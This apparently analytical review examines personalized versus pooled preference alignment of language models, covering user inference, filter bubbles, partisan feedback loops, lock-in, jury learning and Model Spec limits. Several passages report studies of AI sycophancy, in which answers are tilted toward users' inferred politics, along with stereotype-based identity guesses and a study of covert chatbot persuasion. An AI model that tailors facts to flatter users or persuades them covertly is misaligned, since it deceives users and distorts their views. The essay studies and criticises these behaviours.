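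A developer can shift the errors toward high-income students by having the assistant mention the grant whenever it is in doubt. If the assistant recognizes 98% of low-income students and only 50% of high-income ones, it is right just 60% of the time, but the average benefit is 3.52. That is the same average as recognizing 90% of each group, and low-income students do better, getting 19.6 on average instead of 18. To shift the errors this way, the developer has to know which mistake is more harmful, and comparisons of answers don't contain that information.

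### How well systems recognize real users

No one has directly measured q for a deployed assistant. *P-GenRM* (2026) gives a rough idea of how well a reward model can predict individual choices. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models' answers, its accuracy was 60% with one earlier preference from the user and 73% with three, and a fourth didn't help. On PRISM, accuracy was between 65% and 68%. Some of these errors reflect people's own inconsistency, so a system might sort users into groups more accurately than it predicts their individual choices.

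Guessing users' traits from their conversations can also go wrong. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used a language model to infer lasting facts about 47 real users from their chats. Human annotators found 22% more of these inferences doubtful or wrong than when the model used artificial conversations. Over half of the doubtful ones relied on too little evidence, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. Others mistook details of a task for facts about the user, such as inferring from a made-up cover letter that the user had five years of experience in marketing. Similarly, a wealthy student who asked for help with an essay on poverty could get advice meant for low-income applicants.

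Language models also tended to use too much of what they had inferred. Annotators considered about 20% of the facts relevant to a new request, while the models picked 40% to 60%. Even when the models received only facts that most annotators considered relevant, the annotators judged 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than generic ones. The annotators weren't the users, who might have valued some of these answers more.

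Demographic details are a particularly weak basis for guessing what a user prefers. In PRISM-X, a model that received only a description of the user's age, gender, employment and similar details averaged a rating of 52 out of 100. A fuller summary that included the user's past preferences raised this to 59, and the learned code raised it to 65, although shorter answers account for part of the difference.

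*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) found that language models infer who a user is from stereotyped cues in a conversation. For some groups, the inference persisted even after the user stated a different identity. The paper cites earlier research in which models gave lower-quality answers to users they took to be from minority groups. Someone from an ethnic minority who wants the same answers as most people could therefore be worse off with a system that personalizes by guessing, and telling the system that its guess is wrong may not fix this. The researchers largely overcame the problem in artificial conversations by having the developer's side of the system adjust the model's internal representation of the user to match the stated identity, which users can't do themselves.

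## Filter bubbles and uniform answers

Even a system that judges a user's preferences correctly may narrow the user's views by giving answers the user likes. The writer Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" for this effect on websites that adapt to each visitor. Gârbacea accepts that a personalized language model could have the same effect, perhaps more strongly, because it analyses and summarizes information as well as choosing what to show. Merging preferences carries the opposite risk, because people's views could converge if everyone consults one model with one outlook.

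The filter-bubble argument has four steps: the model adapts to a user's opinions, the user sees fewer opposing views, the user's opinions harden, and groups with different opinions drift apart. Any step can fail even if the previous one holds. For example, a model may change its wording without leaving out any arguments, and people may read one-sided answers without changing their minds.

### Do models adapt to a user's politics?

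Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT the opinions of two invented users. The conservative user opposed legal abortion and diversity programs, put gun rights above gun control and worried about vaccination. The liberal user held the opposite views. Neither named a party. The researchers then asked eight questions on other subjects. ChatGPT mentioned "economy" and "local" more often in its answers to the conservative user, and "democracy" and "global" more often in its answers to the liberal user.

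They also asked the questions with no opinions on record, and the answers were most like those given to the liberal user. If this holds generally, a shared model confirms one side's outlook more than the other's, and merging preferences doesn't remove the bubble for everyone. But the experiment used three accounts and one model whose answers vary by chance.

A model's default politics are also hard to determine. Standard questionnaires usually place leading models on the political left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that these results are linked to sycophancy, because a model adapts its answers to whoever seems to be asking.

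*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* gives a theoretical reason to expect adaptation. It models an AI that knows more than the person it advises and whose objective combines accuracy with how well off that person feels. The AI best meets this objective by tilting its advice towards what the person would like to believe. People who expect the tilt can discount it but still learn less, because the advice responds less to the facts. Anyone who doesn't expect the tilt mistakes agreement for information. Training on users' ratings may create a similar objective, since the PRISM-X participants rated sycophantic conversations more highly.

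### Do users meet fewer opposing views?

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 people in the United States to research a controversial question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and write a short essay. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a chatbot built on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. For each topic, all the systems drew on the same 47 documents: 18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral. The chatbot had instructions to stay neutral.

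The researchers took the share of each person's queries that fitted their existing opinion and subtracted the share that went against it. For example, a query about the benefits of funding sanctuary cities would fit the opinion of someone who supports the funding. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points with the search engine and 15 to 16 points with the chatbot. Participants made only three or four queries each, so the chatbot's difference amounts to about half a query per person.

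People's stated attitudes didn't change significantly with any of the systems, and their essays were equally one-sided whichever system they used. Everyone then rated two new articles, one on each side. On a five-point scale, chatbot users agreed with the article that matched their view 1.8 to 1.9 points more than with the opposing one. For people who had used the search engine, the difference was 0.8 points.

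The narrowing came from the questions people asked, since this chatbot did not adapt to its users' opinions. Giving everyone the same model therefore wouldn't prevent it. But adaptation can add to the effect, as in a second experiment with 213 people, where a chatbot that reinforced users' opinions made their questions even more one-sided. Counting queries also doesn't measure what people read. A search engine user can ask a neutral question and open only the results they like, and a neutral chatbot may answer a one-sided question by summarizing both sides.

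Later work is more reassuring about what people learn. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports trials with 2,858 people, who learned about as much from talking to a chatbot as from searching the internet themselves. In a survey for the same paper, 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. But people can know more facts and still have heard only one side's arguments.

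### Do opinions change?

Rathje and colleagues reported in 2025 that sycophantic AI makes people's attitudes more extreme and increases overconfidence, a finding that *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) both cite. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, participants discussed issues such as housing and immigration with a chatbot instructed to either strengthen or weaken their views. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could increase it. The evidence therefore conflicts on whether agreement hardens opinions, the step the filter-bubble argument depends on most.

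Tailoring an argument to its audience doesn't seem to make it much more persuasive. *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that customized or interactive messages were much more persuasive than a single generic one. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which personalizing political arguments mattered less than the choice of model and training method, but they also cite a study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential. The main political risk of personalization may therefore be that a model takes the user's side, not that it argues unusually well.

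In an experiment on Facebook during the 2020 US election campaign, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced the content that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The users saw more from other sources, but the researchers detected no effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including hostility to the other party and ideological extremity.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that argued against its users. The 3,160 registered voters recruited for the study first used the researchers' own chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. Another group used an unmodified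 chatbot for those eight weeks, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for payments of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median length of the sentences naming basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

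After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered a hidden argument, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. Even then, 40% never encountered one. Low exposure doesn't fully explain why the hidden arguments had less effect than one open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did receive the arguments was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested they would give the chatbot more chances to raise the arguments did receive more of them, but didn't change their minds more.

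Both experiments exposed people to more disagreement, so neither directly tests a filter bubble. The Facebook users had also had years to form their opinions, and a few months may be too short to change them. Still, both results make it less likely that a modest change in the mix of views quickly changes what people think. AI models may also have fewer opportunities than a news feed to change people's views. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 5.75% of US conversations with its model Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting.

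### Could user feedback drive groups apart?

The models people consult might move apart even if people's opinions stay the same. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen. If Democrats and Republicans choose different models, and each company trains on its own users' feedback, the models will become more different, which gives people more reason to choose by party.

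Their evidence that people sort this way comes from a companion experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 points in a later one that paid for accurate answers. Overall, 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before. The researchers' figures imply that about 77% of those who saw brand names did so, compared with about 65% of those who saw only neutral labels, so brand loyalty is only part of the explanation.

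To find out what feedback from a partisan audience does to a model, they used simulated users:

1. They took the 500 survey questions in their training data on which Democrats and Republicans differed most, and had a model write eight answers to each.
2. For one copy of the model, 90% of the simulated users were Democrats and 10% were Republicans. For the other copy, the shares were reversed.
3. Each simulated user preferred the answer with the most support in their party to the one with the least.
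4. The researchers trained both copies on these choices by direct preference optimization and compared them on 160 new questions with large partisan gaps.

They did this five times with each of three open models. The two copies answered 12% to 41% of the new questions differently. In a separate test, they trained a single copy of each model on a balanced mix of feedback in which every example stated the user's party. The last column shows how often stating a different party changed that copy's answer.

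| Model | Two copies, strong training | Two copies, lighter training | One copy, user's party stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% | 3–4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | not tested | inconsistent across prompts |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% | 19–24% |

In all five runs with each model, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that were more popular with Democrats on average. For a given model, this would happen by chance once in 32 times. The percentages are less certain, because two copies can differ through random variation in training, and the researchers didn't measure that variation by training pairs on the same mix of users. The effect also spread beyond the subjects of the feedback, most clearly in Qwen. When the researchers left a policy area out of training, Qwen's two copies still disagreed on 34% to 40% of questions in that area.

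Pooling feedback removed most of the differences between the copies. In a test with a smaller version of Qwen, the copies gave different answers to 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own audience. This fell to 16.9% when half of each copy's feedback came from the whole population, and to 3.8% when all of it did. The researchers ran each condition only once.

The single Mistral copy learned from balanced feedback but still answered Democrats and Republicans differently on about a fifth of questions. Pooling therefore keeps answers alike only if the model, unlike a personalized one, can't use the user's party to select whose preferences to follow. Törnberg and colleagues suggest that personalization might make people less likely to leave for a rival model but also separate them, less visibly, within one system. They ran this test, too, only once per model.

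### How strong could the spiral become?

Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 people choosing repeatedly among four models. Each model has a political position z between −1 and 1. At each step, it moves towards the average feedback f from its current users, and back towards a neutral position shared by all the models:

new z = z + η(f − z) − λz

Here η is how strongly the model responds to feedback, λ is the strength of the pull back to neutral, and f is the audience's position. If the audience never changed, the model would settle at ηf / (η + λ). With the researchers' usual values of 0.05 for η and 0.01 for λ, that is 83% of the way to the audience's position. Raising λ to 0.05 stops it halfway. If all the models learn from everyone's pooled feedback, they share the same f and their differences fade.

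In the simulation, a model that starts slightly to the left attracts more left-leaning users, whose feedback moves it further left. With the usual parameter values, small initial differences grew into lasting ones. With other values that also fit the human data, they didn't, so the simulation shows that this feedback loop is possible, but not that it is likely.

The 90/10 audiences are also far more partisan than the experiment with real people suggests. With only two models and equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a 19.9-point gap would give each model an audience split about 60/40. On the simulation's scale, the average user would then be only a quarter as far from the centre as in a 90/10 audience. The simulation also exaggerates partisanship by making everyone in a party vote alike. The spiral also requires people to notice the differences this training creates and choose models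 accordingly, which Törnberg and colleagues haven't shown.

In this account, each company merges its own users' preferences, so the companies' user groups drift apart even without personalization. Pooling preferences within each company wouldn't prevent this if the companies had different audiences. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference datasets and independent audits, but companies have reasons to protect their data and cater to their existing users. Pooling also doesn't settle whose preferences should define the common target.

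### Do shared models make people's writing alike?

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 45 to write unaided and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini. Of those 55, 27 had it write much of the text. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher in relative terms among these heavy users than in the unaided group. If 30% of unaided essays were neutral, for example, about 51% of heavy users' essays would be.

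The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may be more willing to let a model write for them. The 28 light users' essays resembled those of the unaided group. Twelve of these users refused to have the model write any of their essay.

Gârbacea cites the result as an effect of "prolonged model exposure" and as a sign that merged training suppresses diverse viewpoints. But the participants wrote only one essay each, and the trial didn't include a personalized model for comparison. Participants could also have written a neutral essay without changing their opinion.

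A second study by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids the problem of self-selection. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed, and had three AI models revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' revisions changed the essays in many directions, while the models made larger changes that pushed the essays towards support for self-driving cars. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model asked only to correct the grammar changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", reversing the meaning.

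This is good evidence that models from different companies can push writing in a common direction. It is less clear that people's opinions shift the same way. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote with an assistant configured to favour one side. The participants' essays and their later opinions both moved towards that side.

Merged preferences may not be the main cause of uniform answers. Models also learn from similar text, developers often show annotators candidate answers that vary little, and policy training can amplify a majority's preference. Letting each user choose a reward would do little to make answers more varied if all the available models had learned to respond in the same ways.

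Users may not complain, either. In the essay trial, heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who wrote unaided. A developer who trained a model only on satisfaction ratings could miss this loss of creativity and voice.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests how a shared view could become permanent. A model learns what people believe and repeats it to them. They take this as independent confirmation and become more confident. The model then learns from that confidence, so the same evidence is counted repeatedly.

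In their mathematical version, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps collecting noisy evidence. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means treating it as equally trustworthy as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain not to settle on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

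With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to be above 0.1. Below the threshold, everyone's estimate converges on the truth.

The researchers argue that the danger remains with personalization, which only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. But under their formula, lock-in looks much harder in a small one. For one person and one AI to lock in, the product of the two weights must exceed 1, so at least one side must give the other's belief more weight than its own.

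This advantage depends on keeping the weights the same as the number of users changes. If the AI instead averages its users' beliefs, giving each a weight of 1/(N − 1), the number of users cancels out, and lock-in requires λ₂ to exceed 1 however many people the AI serves. On that assumption, neither design is safer. The risk depends on whether people trust the system more than their own judgment, so a personalized assistant could be worse if people trust it more because it knows them. The model also leaves out conversations between people and any fact-checking.

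Qiu and colleagues then had a small language model play 100 people discussing political questions with an "authority" that summarized everyone's views. Opinions on the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg started in two camps and were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. This shows the mechanism at work among simulated people, and the researchers set how much those people trusted the authority.

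The evidence about real people comes from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. After some new versions came out, the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower, although it rose in other cases. The drops fit the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or encourage people to use it for different tasks.

### Is explicit choice safer than inference?

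Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave ChatGPT the opinions of invented users, either by typing them into its custom instructions or by letting its memory feature pick them up from conversation. Both methods affected the answers in similar ways. But a user who types in an opinion on abortion isn't necessarily asking for answers that agree with it. A setting gives users a real choice about political slant only if they are told what it will change.

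A user who knowingly chooses a conservative or liberal assistant can switch it off or allow for its slant, as people who expect a tilt do in the theory of political advice. If the assistant infers users' preferences instead, someone who never wanted a slanted assistant may get one. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* points out that people asking about politics may be ambivalent, angry or just testing the system, so a model that guesses from their tone or history what they want to hear will drift towards agreeing with them.

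Letting users explicitly choose an assistant could still narrow what committed partisans see, because many would choose one that agrees with them. The same article cites research suggesting that users prefer personalized chatbots that share their politics, even though these chatbots leave them less informed. In an article from Stanford's business school, the researcher Hall says that choosing among models with different politics would make people feel less coerced, but asks whether it is good for people to choose a model that only tells them what they already believe.

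Explicit choice therefore seems safer for people who don't want a filter bubble, but not necessarily for people who do. None of these studies compares the two methods' effects on opinions. The risk also depends on what people can choose. A setting for answer length doesn't favour either party, but a 53-word answer has less room for objections than a 356-word one.

### Does it help to require other views?

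Gârbacea proposes that personalized systems satisfy users' preferences as far as possible while showing them a minimum range of views. Many people say they don't want to be in a filter bubble, so this rule may serve a preference they already have. It could also help Ann and Ben, who each wanted the other to hear objections. They couldn't reach the outcome they both preferred by choosing separately, but the rule could give it to them.

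Research on search engines and news sites is modestly encouraging. Sharma and colleagues review designs that show agreeable information first, emphasize the expertise behind an opposing view, or point out common ground. These designs generally led people to read more varied material, but often only those who were already open to other views.

If only one company followed a rule requiring its chatbot to present other views, some of its users might leave for a more agreeable assistant. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, users whose chatbot argued against them in passing rated it about 0.12 standard deviations more biased than the control group did, and were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They used it as much as everyone else during the trial, but the researchers were paying them to. The open conversation changed far more minds, but people rated that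 chatbot 1.28 standard deviations more biased than one that discussed an unrelated topic.

Presenting an opposing case may annoy people less than arguing for it, and people may be more open to hearing it from an AI. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more receptive to an opposing message when they thought an AI had written it. They were also more willing to share it and look for more information, and felt less hostile towards the other side.

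Whether a requirement works depends on its purpose. In the Facebook experiment, people saw more from the other side and their attitudes stayed the same. That is discouraging if the purpose is to change opinions, but the intervention succeeded if the purpose is to ensure that people hear the other side before making up their own minds. By this second standard, a chatbot that moved support for a policy by 21 percentage points would be concerning, since it would have replaced a filter bubble with persuasion by the company that runs it.

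## What users may choose and who sets the limits

A rule that chatbots must present opposing views limits what their users can choose. Most defenders of letting each user choose accept some limits, so much of their dispute with defenders of a shared reward is about what the limits should be and who should set them.

### Two ways to sort the limits

Gârbacea sorts behaviour into three tiers, mainly by whether it affects anyone besides the user.

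| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Free to personalize | Tone, length, format, technical level |
| Personalize with safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, emotional conversations, vulnerable users |
| The same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms third parties |

In the middle tier, users must be able to see, control and challenge how a system adapts to them. The developer must also actively prevent the system from reinforcing biased or harmful patterns.

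*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) sorts limits by who sets them. At the top level, the model's provider must restrict content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material and threats of violence. At the second level, the provider, or another company building an application on the model, can add its own rules. These can forbid content or require it, such as several viewpoints on whether cannabis should be legal. Users decide the rest, and no lower level can override a higher one. If the provider of a widely used model forbids something, no application built on that model can offer it.

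In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) expect companies to set different rules at the middle level. One company might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values, while another might permit only centrist positions. The 2023 paper leaves open what principles a company should use to decide which legal content to restrict. Gârbacea's tiers offer such a principle, but it works better for some requests than for others.

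### Four requests

Suppose users ask for a blunter tone, a one-sided answer on abortion, a false claim about vaccines, and demeaning content about someone else.

| Request | Gârbacea's tier | Who could forbid it in the 2023 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Blunter tone | Free to personalize | A company, for its own product |
| One-sided answer on abortion | With safeguards | A company |
| False claim about vaccines | Same for everyone | A company, unless the law already does |
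| Demeaning content about a third party | Same for everyone | The law if the content is illegal, otherwise a company |

The blunter tone is the easiest case. Kirk and colleagues think it may be acceptable for a user to want a rude or sarcastic model. But emotional conversations are in Gârbacea's middle tier, so a user who chose bluntness for essay feedback might still need a gentler answer when writing about a death in the family.

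A student who asks for the strongest case against abortion before a debate knows that the answer will leave out the other side. But someone who sets an assistant to take one side in every conversation may forget the setting and mistake its answers for neutral summaries. If every answer had to include Gârbacea's minimum range of views, even the student couldn't get a one-sided answer. A developer could instead label one-sided answers and offer the opposing case separately.

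Gârbacea would not let a system adapt to a preference for misinformation. OpenAI's March 2026 account of the Model Spec is more permissive, making truthfulness a default that users can override only by explicit instruction. The company reasons that having users ask openly for "a different factual stance" keeps the change visible. Hard rules against physical harm still apply, and the account doesn't discuss vaccines.

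The explicit instruction makes sense for a novelist who needs a character to say that vaccines cause autism. The novelist isn't deceived, and banning the sentence would rule out the character. It makes less sense for someone who wants the model to confirm, as a fact, that their child doesn't need a measles vaccine. They may know they asked for this stance and still rely on the answer. Limiting what the model sincerely asserts would separate these cases better than limiting which sentences it may write.

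Demeaning content differs from a rude tone because its target hasn't agreed to it. OpenAI's account says that a model should generally comply when users ask it to "roast" them, or mock them for fun. A colleague who is the subject of a similar joke hasn't asked for it. But an insulting poem about a former boss may never affect the boss if the user reads it once and deletes it, whereas it will if the user sends it to the whole office. The model may receive the same request in both cases.

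### When does an answer affect only the user?

The poem shows that the effect of an answer can depend on what the user does later. Other effects appear only across many answers. A single one-sided answer about abortion is very unlikely to change an election, but millions of them might. All of them could still pass a test that is applied to each answer separately.

Even a choice of length can affect other people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that helps doctors take clinical notes, which affects patients, families, insurers and hospital administrators even though they don't use it. If a doctor sets the model to write short notes and it leaves out an allergy, the patient bears the risk. A general chatbot could therefore let users choose any length, while a hospital's application might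 restrict the choice. Ziems and colleagues concede that listing everyone a system affects can seem intractable. They advise designers to identify the people with the most at stake early and involve them throughout.

Gârbacea's universal tier also covers more than effects on other people. It includes content that could harm the user, and factual accuracy even when a false answer would mislead only the person who asked. The distinction between internal and external effects doesn't justify protecting people from their own choices, though there may be other good reasons to do so. Such limits also conflict with Gârbacea's argument that people should set their own standards.

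In their 2024 paper, Kirk and colleagues sketch how different philosophical accounts of freedom lead to different limits. John Stuart Mill's harm principle could permit any personalization that harms nobody else. Kantian ethics could also require respect for other people's dignity, which might rule out the insulting poem even if the boss never saw it. Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas might ask whether personal choices support the common good, which could count against an assistant that always takes one political side. Users disagree about these principles too, so a developer can't settle the limits just by choosing a philosophy.

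### Why limits bring aggregation back

People who disagree about answer length can each have the length they prefer. But setting a limit that applies to everyone requires someone to turn their conflicting views into one decision, which is the problem that per-user selection was supposed to avoid.

Suppose 5% of users belong to a religious community and want advice about fasting during an illness to start from its teachings. Of the other 95%, three in five think such answers are unsafe and should be unavailable to anyone. In a simple vote, 57% of all users would choose to ban these answers, and the community would lose an option that the others never had to use. On this question, its members would be no better off than with a single reward for everyone.

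Some of the 57% may have evidence that the advice would hurt children or other people who haven't chosen it. Others may just dislike an assistant giving religious answers. The vote on limits counts both groups, so it can bring back the "nosy" preferences in Sen's paradox. A developer could ask voters to say whom the option would harm and how, but someone would still have to judge their reasons.

A majority can also exclude a minority without a vote. This can happen, for example, when a developer removes the rewards that disagree most with annotators, as in the pruning method of Halpern and colleagues.

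Bounded personalization still leaves fewer questions to decide collectively, because users can choose for themselves how long an answer about necklaces should be, for example. People may also agree more about the remaining questions. Li, Lipton and Liu expect users to want much the same thing on safety and factual accuracy. But people who agree on "no harmful content" can still disagree about whether advice about fasting is harmful.

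### How could a minority protect its choices?

A developer could require more than a simple majority for a ban. With a two-thirds threshold, the ban on religious advice about fasting would fail, because only 57% support it. But if three quarters of the other users wanted the ban, total support would be 71% and the ban would pass. A supermajority rule therefore protects a small group only if enough other users side with that group.

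The threshold also makes it harder to ban what the rules already allow. If the same community wants to stop a model from producing demeaning jokes about its members, it needs the votes of two thirds of all users, most of whom the jokes don't target. A developer could require a supermajority for removing protections for third parties rather than for adding them, but would then have to decide in advance which proposals count as protections.

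Rights could protect some choices from being overridden by any vote. For instance, a charter might guarantee that users can choose an assistant's tone and ask for answers from within their own religion, while protecting third parties from threats. In Kirk and colleagues' 2023 scheme, the law and the companies can each take options away from users, and no level guarantees that any will remain. Adding rights would fill this gap, although people would still disagree about which rights to include and how to apply them when they conflict.

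Gârbacea suggests that "transparent deliberation and contestable processes" can make limits legitimate, as they do for laws in societies whose members disagree about values. Through deliberation, the majority might learn that the community's advice already exempts people who are ill, or the community might learn why doctors are worried. Deliberation can clear up misunderstandings and improve a proposal, but if people still disagree, the group needs a rule for deciding.

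A right to contest the limits would help people who were overlooked when the limits were set. Most of the rights Gârbacea describes concern a user's own profile. Users could see what a system has inferred about them, correct it, delete it or opt out. These rights wouldn't help someone whose profile is accurate but whose preferred option is forbidden. That person would need a way to appeal the limit to someone who can change it. Legal systems have courts for this, but an AI company usually both writes and interprets its rules.

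Users could also leave for a company with different limits. This can help a minority without requiring everybody to agree, but only if some company finds it worthwhile to serve them. It also weakens protection for third parties, because users who want demeaning content can leave too. Some people could avoid company limits entirely by running a model themselves. Kirk and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that once a model is openly available, anyone with enough skill and computing power could run a personalized system on it.

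### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to make the merging of views more visible in classifiers, which sort content into categories such as toxic and acceptable. When a classifier is trained on majority labels, its operators cannot see whose views prevailed.

In jury learning, the operator chooses what kinds of people should decide and how many seats each kind gets. The system then works as follows:

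1. It learns to predict how each annotator in the training data would rate a new comment.
2. It fills the seats with annotators who fit the operator's description.
3. It predicts each juror's rating and combines them into a verdict.
4. It repeats this with other jurors who fit the same description, and reports the median result.

The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people found in a large existing dataset. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications, so the choice of jurors matters, but this doesn't show that the new classifications were better. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings more accurately than a standard model trained on merged ratings, with an average error of 0.62 compared with 1.05.

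The system can also find the smallest change in a jury's membership that would reverse its decision, which could help someone contest a limit. If replacing one juror in twelve would lift a ban on religious advice, the ban depends on a close decision about who should sit on the jury. But the operator still assigns the seats and could pick jurors to get the verdict it wants.

### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

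In May 2026, Freedman extended the idea from classifiers to models that write answers. Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment keeps each person's reward separate and merges preferences only when the model chooses an answer.

1. The developer fits basis rewards and personal weights to comparisons from identified annotators, as in LoRe.
2. When a question arrives, a language model writes several varied answers.
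3. The developer selects a jury of personal rewards, and each one ranks all the answers.
4. A voting rule picks the winner, which becomes the model's reply.
5. As values change, new people answer a small selection of the original questions and join the pool of possible jurors.

Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place votes. Language models often write several nearly identical answers, and under simpler rules these could split the votes of people who agree. Under instant runoff, adding a near copy of an answer doesn't change the result.

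The experiment used simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Freedman set how much weight each century's jurors gave to six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Rewards fitted to 20 comparisons from each juror ordered 86% to 91% of answer pairs correctly. Juries of 30 then chose among numbered answers to three questions. The table shows the answer that won most often across 200 random selections of jurors. Where two numbers appear, the winner depended on the voting rule.

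| Question | 16th century | 20th century | 21st century | Mixed, plurality or instant runoff | Mixed, Borda or Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 1 or 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 4 or 9 | 3 | 3 |

The voting rule mattered most for the mixed juries, which drew equally from the three centuries. On gender equality and marriage, they usually chose the 16th-century jury's favourite under plurality voting or instant runoff, and the 20th-century jury's favourite under the Borda count or the Copeland rule. The 21st-century jury's favourite did not usually win under any of these rules, although a third of the mixed jurors came from that century. A minority can therefore have seats on a jury without influencing the result.

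The experiment can't show how well the method would work with real people, because Freedman chose both the moral concerns and the simulated jurors' values. But it does make the merging visible, since an auditor could see how each juror ranked the answers and test another voting rule without retraining anything.

Freedman also proves a limit on how far a jury can fall behind changing values. Suppose the developer recruits the same number of jurors in each period, keeps those from the last ω periods, and the population's values move by at most δ per period. Then the distance between the jury's values and the population's is at most

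estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ / 2

The first term comes from fitting each juror's reward imperfectly, the second from having a finite jury, and the third from keeping older jurors. With a window of five periods, the average juror joined two periods ago, so the third term is 2δ. A shorter window makes the jury more current but leaves fewer jurors, which tends to increase the sampling error.

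For users, a jury is still a form of aggregation, because its choice doesn't depend on who is asking. But a developer who has kept individual rewards could use a jury for questions that need a common answer and each user's own reward for tone and length. Someone would still have to decide which questions go to the jury, who sits on it and which answers it can choose from.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

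OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) promised AI that would be "customizable by each user up to limits defined by society". The company accepted that this would mean allowing output that it and others might strongly disagree with. It also warned that extreme customization could produce models that "mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". It wanted the public to help decide the defaults and the hard limits, and said that making all these decisions alone would break its commitment to avoid concentrating power.

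OpenAI has since given users more control. ChatGPT gained settings in which users can describe the traits they want it to have, how it should talk to them and any rules it should follow, according to OpenAI. The March 2026 account of the Model Spec distinguishes three kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Example | Can users change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | No help with making a bomb | No |
| User-level default | Truthfulness, objectivity | Only by explicit instruction |
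| Guideline | Tone, style | Yes, and the model may infer the change from context |

The limits in the middle row are stricter for inferred personalization than for explicit choice. A model may write more casually when the user does, but it shouldn't change its account of the facts based on a guess about the user's politics.

The public has had less influence over the limits than the 2023 statement suggested. After its 2025 survey, OpenAI decided for itself which changes to adopt. Anyone at the company can propose changes to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI also considers outside comments.

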